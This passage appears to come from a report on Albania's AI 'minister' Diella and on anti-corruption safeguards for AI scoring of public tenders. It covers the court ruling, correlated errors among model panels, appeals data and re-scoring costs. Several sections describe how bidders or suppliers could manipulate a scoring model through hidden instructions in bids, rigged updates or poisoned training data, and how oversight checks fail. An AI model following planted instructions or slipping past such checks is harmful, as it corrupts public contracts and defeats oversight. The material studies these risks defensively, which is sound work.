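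In November Rama announced a second AI system, Gjoni, to handle several procurement processes alongside Diella. In remarks quoted in Albeu's *Pas “Diellës”, krijohet “Gjoni”*, he spoke of a time when the two systems would have much more control of the process, so they evidently didn't have it yet. He also said that the process would not take place behind Diella's screen, as people had first been told, and that anyone with a complaint could follow it and check the documents by hand.

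We therefore can't learn from this case whether an AI system awards contracts more honestly than officials do. Diella was not supervising the tenders in question, so the AKSHI arrests aren't evidence that it failed to prevent corruption, and a fall in corruption since September 2025 wouldn't be evidence that it succeeded.

### The constitutional challenge

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the decrees that mention Diella. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure without a basis in the constitution. The Court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November.

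The Court rejected three possible grounds for reviewing the decrees. It can review general rules in the abstract, but these provisions applied only to Rama. It can settle disputes over the powers of state bodies, but the members had not shown that anyone had infringed their own powers. It can check whether a person is eligible for a constitutional office, but Diella is not a person and, according to the Court, does not hold such an office. *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) reports that the Court saw Diella as a tool for processing data, with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently.

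The Court did not rule that making Diella a minister was constitutional, as ATV points out in *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke*. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented because they thought a minister must be a human who can take political and legal responsibility. They also objected to treating the title as mere image-making. A third judge agreed with the result but warned that the Court's broad reasoning might make later challenges harder.

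*Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the Court's statement that the rules on ministers' eligibility and incompatible functions do not apply to Diella. Those rules help keep people with conflicting interests out of the cabinet. If Diella is exempt because it is a tool, the government needs some other way to examine the interests of the people who build and run it.

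The Court rejected the case, so it did not strike down or change anything, but it did set out some general principles. A technological system cannot create, extend or transfer public powers, and the body or official that legally holds a power remains responsible for using it. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the Court also called for human oversight, a clear legal framework and a way to suspend a system if someone might have manipulated its data.

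They also complicate Rama's claim that he is responsible for Diella. If a ministry uses Diella's score to award a road contract, the official with the legal power to award it seems to be responsible too under the Court's principle. A losing bidder would then have two people to question, and each could blame the other unless the law specified what each was responsible for.

### Who gains discretion?

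Klitgaard's formula separates the power to decide from the job title. When a ministry buys a road, its officials write the requirements, disqualify bids and rank the rest. If Diella ranked the bids, the officials would lose some of this discretion, and the people who control Diella's instructions and data would gain it. Under current arrangements, many of those people would work at AKSHI.

Before Diella, a dishonest AKSHI manager could favour a firm in the agency's own technology contracts. If Diella scored bids for the whole government, such a manager might also be able to affect contracts for roads and hospitals. A measure proposed to reduce corruption would then give more influence over tenders to an agency under investigation for rigging them. This may never happen, but it would be a risk even if a court cleared every current suspect.

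Diella wouldn't end the state's monopoly either. A firm that wants to build a public road must still persuade the state to hire it, and if one system scored every tender, the firm would have only one scorer to influence. Citizens also have less choice now. OCCRP reported that about 95 per cent of state services are available only online, and that one pensioner paid a private shop about $12 to print a family certificate that the portal provides free. No clerk can demand a bribe for that certificate, and the shop's charge is legal, but people who can't use a computer still have to pay someone.

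The effect on accountability depends partly on the bidders. Tirana Times reported that complaints could have changed the rankings in some of the suspect tenders. A firm that loses unfairly has the motive and knowledge to complain, which makes detection more likely. If the kidnapping allegation is true, the group attacked this safeguard directly. Rama was right that software doesn't fear reprisals, but bidders do, and putting software in the tender office would not have protected Meçe.

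Even a system that scores bids perfectly can choose only among the bids it receives. SPAK accuses three businessmen of helping the scheme through fictitious invoices and sham participation in tenders. Suppose a computer network is worth €1.2 million, and the state receives bids of €1.9 million, €2 million and €2.1 million from firms that secretly work together. A system that picks the cheapest acceptable bid will choose the first, and the state will overpay by €700,000. Software could help detect this collusion if it also looked for suspicious patterns across many tenders, as South Korea's BRIAS does.

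So far, most of the accountability has come from SPAK, whose prosecutors have also arrested a former president, the mayor of Tirana and a deputy prime minister. The arrests don't prove guilt, but they do show that SPAK is willing to investigate powerful people. Diella has no comparable record and doesn't reduce the need for prosecutors.

### On whom does Diella depend?

Lessig's theory doesn't cover the alleged crimes at AKSHI, since a box of banknotes is ordinary bribery. His idea of dependence corruption is more useful for examining Diella's position if all the accused turn out to be innocent.

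The outcome of a tender should depend on procurement law and the merits of the bids. Diella depends on AKSHI, an agency that can change the system. Prime Minister Rama answers for Diella and has authority over both. If his party's supporters bid for a contract, his political interests could conflict with the state's interest in the best bid. No published evidence shows that Rama has interfered with Diella.

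Diella also depends on Microsoft for its underlying technology. Microsoft might care who supplies the Albanian state's computers, though it has little reason to care who builds a road. Whether this matters depends on details the government has not published, such as how much of the scoring the language models would do.

The Albanian government has a reason to make Diella look successful. Rama won the 2025 election promising to bring Albania into the European Union by 2030, and the EU expects progress against corruption first. The government can present a digital minister more easily than it can produce a long series of clean tenders. In *OCCRP*, Bojan Perkov of the SHARE Foundation warns that spectacular announcements about AI may serve as political propaganda rather than reform. Appointing Diella has not been enough to persuade the EU, which still considers corruption in Albania's public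 sector a serious problem.

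## Which safeguards follow from the theories, and do they work for AI systems?

When Rama made Diella a minister, he used one of Klitgaard's remedies for corruption, changing the agents who do the work. Klitgaard listed four others: alter incentives, gather information that makes detection and punishment more likely, change the relationship between agents and citizens, and raise the social cost of corruption. He warned that any of them can do more harm than good if it creates enough expense and red tape. He was thinking of human agents, so some of his remedies don't work on software. Lessig's theory adds another, ending the office's dependence on people whose interests conflict with its purpose.

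### Klitgaard's remedies without a human agent

Changing the agents normally means hiring competent and honest people. A city can test a model far more thoroughly than a job applicant, by running a copy on thousands of old bids that experts have already scored. This remedy therefore still works, provided that the supplier can't replace the model after the test and the examiner is impartial. Kim and colleagues found that when one model grades another's answers, it overrates models weaker than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. The inflation was especially strong for models from the same company or family, so a city shouldn't let a supplier's own model grade the supplier's work.

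Incentives still affect suppliers and bidders, though not the software itself. A supplier paid for each file closed will build a fast system, while one whose fee depends on independent checks has more reason to build an accurate one. The city can also ban firms from future tenders if they manipulate their bids.

Gathering information still works, since auditors can replay a system's old decisions, but somebody has to pay for the checks.

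The mayor of La Paz published a manual in the three national languages to change the relationship between officials and residents. According to Klitgaard, it explained simply what people needed to get a permit, build a house or start a business. A builder who knows the requirements has less need to pay an official to interpret them. A city that uses an AI system could publish its criteria, get a second opinion from another model, and let people appeal to an official, each of which helps in some cases.

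Making corruption more shameful doesn't deter software, which feels no shame, though publicity can still embarrass the supplier and the managers who chose the system. A code of conduct for a model is just another instruction, and Vedanta and Kumaraguru published no corruption rates for the charter they proposed in their simulated government. Losing these safeguards may not matter much, because codes of conduct and better training make little difference in very corrupt countries even for human officials, according to Klitgaard's *A Primer for the London Anti-Corruption Summit* (2016).

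### How much does a second model add?

If a city asks several models to score each bid, a trick that fools one of them may not fool the others. The benefit depends on how often the models make the same mistakes. Statisticians estimate the benefit with an effective number of votes, k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models count as nine votes if their errors are unrelated, but as only one if their errors are identical.

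Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models provided 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 effective votes. The panel was right 72 per cent of the time, about the same as its best member, whereas independent models with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11 per cent of that gap. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong in 9 per cent of cases.

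Newer and more accurate models may be even less independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92 per cent of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three provided only 1.4 effective votes. Adding three Gemini models and five small open ones raised this to 3.8. On one set of questions, the larger panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the original three (91.5 per cent against 93.3), but on another it was more accurate (71.3 per cent against 68.0).

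The effective number of votes measures how much independent evidence a panel provides, not how often the panel is right. For a city worried about manipulation, a small model that makes different mistakes could therefore be more useful as an alarm than as a voter. The city could let its best model score every bid and send a bid to an official whenever the small model gives it a very different score. The main drawback would be the time officials spend on false alarms, since weak models will raise many of them. The city would also have to test the panel against actual manipulation attempts, because models that differ in their ordinary mistakes might still follow the same hidden instruction.

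### Appeals to a person

A right to appeal helps only if people use it and the person hearing the appeal can reverse the decision. Appeals are rare in Medicare Advantage, the American programme in which private insurers provide public health cover, mainly to older people, and many treatments need the insurer's approval in advance. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. Only 11.5 per cent of those refusals led to an appeal, but 80.7 per cent of the appeals succeeded at least in part.

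Appeals therefore overturned about 380,000 refusals, while some 3.6 million refusals were never appealed. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and some appeals succeed only because a doctor supplies a missing document, so most of the unappealed refusals may have been right. But if even a tenth were wrong, that would be about 360,000 wrong refusals, nearly as many as appeals overturned. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*, which uses newer figures, puts the success rate of appeals at 67 per cent. Neither report separates decisions made with AI from the rest.

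Who hears the appeal also matters. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, social media users can challenge a platform's decision to remove a post or suspend an account. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30 per cent of the 165 million decisions users appealed internally. Outside dispute bodies, which reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed. The cases taken to outside bodies may have been stronger, so the gap doesn't prove that platforms were biased towards their own decisions.

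An outside reviewer also needs access to the records behind a decision. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) states that in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts, platforms were unable or unwilling to provide the content this outside body needed to review the decision. A city could avoid this problem by requiring its supplier to hand over the records of any disputed decision.

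Even well-run appeals will miss many corrupt favours. A builder who gets a permit for unsafe plans won't complain, and the family that later lives in the house may never learn how he got it. A firm that loses a rigged tender has a reason to challenge it, but may not suspect anything unless it can see enough of the scoring. Offices therefore also need random checks of decisions that nobody contests.

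### Controlling what the system reads and learns

A city can guard against hidden instructions in bids by dividing the work between two programs. One reads the bid and fills in a form with fixed fields, such as the price, the completion date and the number of similar projects. The other uses a model to score the form and never sees the bidder's prose. If the fields accept only numbers, dates and choices from a list, an instruction to award full marks cannot reach the scoring model.

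A bidder can still fool the first program, but only into filling in the form wrongly, and a clerk can check a price on the form against the price in the bid. Separation does not catch lies in the bid itself, because a false completion date fits the field as well as a true one. It also removes information that the form has no field for. If the city wants to know whether a firm has a sensible plan for keeping a road open during repairs, a person or a program still has to read the plan.

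Training data needs a different safeguard: a record of where each example came from, who added it and when. Suppose a city retrains its model every year on its own decisions, and one developer has supplied 4 per cent of the examples. With this record, the city could see his share and limit it. It could also find and remove a dishonest contractor's examples, then retrain the model. Lamerton and Roger found hidden loyalties more easily by checking training data than by questioning the finished models, so auditors have good reason to demand these records.

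The burden falls mostly on the developer, who may refuse to reveal what the original model was trained on. Even a complete list of web addresses would not have revealed the origin of most of the Chinese state media text that Waight and colleagues found.

### Changing who pays, supplies and evaluates

Lessig wanted to replace the money that makes Congress depend on large donors. Law & Liberty's *The Lost Republic?* describes his plan, which would give every voter a $50 voucher to donate to candidates. Candidates who took voucher money would have to refuse contributions over $100, so they would depend on voters for their funding.

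A city can apply the same idea to the people who pay for, supply and evaluate its AI system. It can pay the full price itself and forbid advertising or sponsorship, which costs more but removes a reason to favour sponsors. It can also keep its own copy of its data and regularly test a replacement system so that it stays free to leave its supplier, although this will seem like a waste of money in most years.

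The best evidence concerns evaluation and comes from Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. In a two-year experiment with 473 factories, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to half of them and paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Other engineers rechecked a random sample of the readings, and in the second year the auditors earned a bonus for accuracy. The auditors' reports became more truthful, and the factories polluted less.

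The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of the new source of payment. It is still strong evidence that evaluators tend to please whoever hires them, and that a government can change this without finding more virtuous evaluators. AI suppliers could pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign the evaluators.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes milder rules for auditors of leading AI companies, including public registers of conflicts of interest, a waiting period before auditors join companies they have audited, and limits on selling those companies other services. If a company pays its auditor directly, the paper suggests that publishing the terms may improve the audit. Disclosure alone seems unlikely to be enough. In Gujarat, factories paid their auditors as part of the official system, and knowing about the payments didn't make the reports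 honest. The paper also notes that many AI experts own shares in the leading companies, so even evaluators paid from a common fund might have a stake in the result. Excluding these experts would leave fewer people able to do the work.

### A vulnerability assessment for an invented city

Suppose a city holds 400 tenders a year and receives 2,000 bids. An AI system scores the bids, and an official signs the contract with the highest scorer. Klitgaard studies procurement by going through it step by step, asking people who know the system how each step should work and what tends to go wrong. The city could interview bidders, its own staff and engineers from the AI system's supplier, and promise them anonymity. It might end up with this list.

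| Step | Who has discretion | Possible abuse | Safeguard | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding who may bid | Officials who write the entry conditions | A condition that only one firm can meet | Publish the conditions early and let firms object | Slower tenders |
| Setting criteria and weights | Procurement managers, and engineers who turn the criteria into instructions | Extra points for a favoured firm's strengths | Two people approve and record each change | More staff time |
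| Scoring | The model, and anyone who can change it or what it reads | Hidden instructions, false claims or a rigged update | Fixed fields and random re-scoring | Re-scoring fees, and less detail about each bid |
| Changing the contract later | The project manager | A firm wins with a low price and then raises it | Publish every price increase | Some delay |
| Paying for the work | Finance staff and site inspectors | Payment for work nobody did | Independent site visits | Inspectors' wages |

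The AI system handles only one of the five steps. If it makes the scoring honest, a corrupt firm may bribe the project manager to approve price increases later, much as officials in Olken's audited villages gave more jobs to relatives. The city therefore shouldn't spend its whole budget checking the model.

To protect the scoring, the city has experts re-score a random share r of the bids. Suppose re-scoring exposes a manipulated bid with probability 0.8, and a supplier manipulates ten bids. Each has a 0.8r chance of exposure, so the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.8r)¹⁰. This chance is 34 per cent if the city re-scores 5 per cent of bids and 83 per cent if it re-scores 20 per cent. If experts charge 400 per bid, re-scoring 5 per cent costs 40,000 a year and re-scoring 20 per cent costs 160,000.

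The extra money also makes a smaller penalty effective. If the ten manipulated bids bring the supplier 500,000 in profit, which he keeps even if caught, a 34 per cent chance of exposure deters him only if the penalty exceeds about 1.5 million. At 83 per cent, about 600,000 is enough. A city that can ban a firm for only a year or two may find the smaller penalty much easier to impose.

These percentages depend heavily on the assumption that re-scoring exposes the trick 80 per cent of the time. If the city saves money by having the same model re-score the bids, the trick will probably work again. If the exposure rate fell from 80 to 10 per cent, the chance of catching the supplier at r = 0.20 would drop from 83 to 18 per cent. A different model would do better only if the trick doesn't also work on it.

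The formula also assumes that the chance of catching a trick is independent for each of the ten bids, but the supplier may use the same trick in all of them. Suppose experts always recognise 80 per cent of tricks and never recognise the others. The chance of catching him at r = 0.20 is then 0.8 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) = 71 per cent, and even re-scoring every bid can't raise it above 80 per cent. The city would gain more by varying its methods than by re-scoring more bids. For example, it could sometimes check a bidder's claims with past customers.

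Small distortions are harder to see. If experts and the model normally differ by about 10 points on a bid, nobody will notice the model giving one firm 5 extra points. Averaged over 100 of the firm's bids, the random differences would shrink to about 1 point, and the 5 extra points would be noticeable. The city should therefore keep its re-scoring results for several years and compare them by firm.

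Random sampling also wastes effort on manipulated bids that lost. Re-scoring all 400 winning bids takes as much work as re-scoring 20 per cent of all bids, and it would raise the chance of exposing any given manipulated winner from 16 to 80 per cent. But it would miss cases in which someone had lowered a rival's score, so the city should re-score some losing bids too. Someone outside the procurement office should choose those losing bids after bidding closes. Otherwise, an official could sell advance notice of which files the experts will see.

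### When safeguards conflict

Publishing the criteria helps honest bidders and makes favouritism easier to spot, but dishonest bidders also learn what to fake, as Ukraine's auditors found when they used a fixed list of warning signs. The city can reduce this conflict by publishing what a bid must achieve while keeping its methods of detecting fraud secret. This works well for requirements that are hard to fake, such as a bank guarantee, but badly for ones that are easy to fake, such as a written safety plan. Keeping the methods secret also gives whoever controls them unchecked power unless an outside auditor can inspect them.

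Using several models can make it harder to say who is responsible. If three models from three suppliers vote on a bid, a losing firm may receive three different explanations, and each supplier can blame the other two. If one model scores the bid and the others only flag possible problems, the firm can be given a single explanation for its score. The city should also name one official who must answer for the result, whatever the models recommend.

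The hardest conflict is over human override. The city needs it to correct absurd scores, but it also gives an official a decision that can be sold, as a hardship clause does. *Subverting Corruption* (Klitgaard, 2000) describes a real health agency, disguised as "PHS", that had put 90 per cent of its contracts out to competitive bidding. After political appointees took over, the share fell below half, because officials declared the other contracts emergencies and awarded them without competition. The agency could hardly have abolished the exception, since emergencies do happen.

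If officials in the invented city overrode the model in 5 per cent of tenders, they would decide 20 contracts a year, and a corrupt firm would try hard to make its contract one of them. The city could require a written reason and a second signature for every override, and have experts re-score all 20. Records also help expose corruption that safeguards fail to prevent. Because the health agency had recorded its emergency contracts, researchers could easily show that most had gone to cronies of the political appointees.

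But those records didn't make anyone act. The president's party had installed a compliant head of the national audit agency, and the attorney general, an old friend of the president, was unwilling to pursue sensitive cases. A mayor who profits from rigged tenders could similarly appoint friendly experts to re-score the bids, or ignore the experts' findings. Klitgaard's advice for such places was to look for allies outside the corrupt group, including journalists, business associations and honest staff, and to give them facts such as the prices neighbouring countries pay for the same goods. An AI system's records could add to those facts, but only if the law lets people outside the mayor's office see them.
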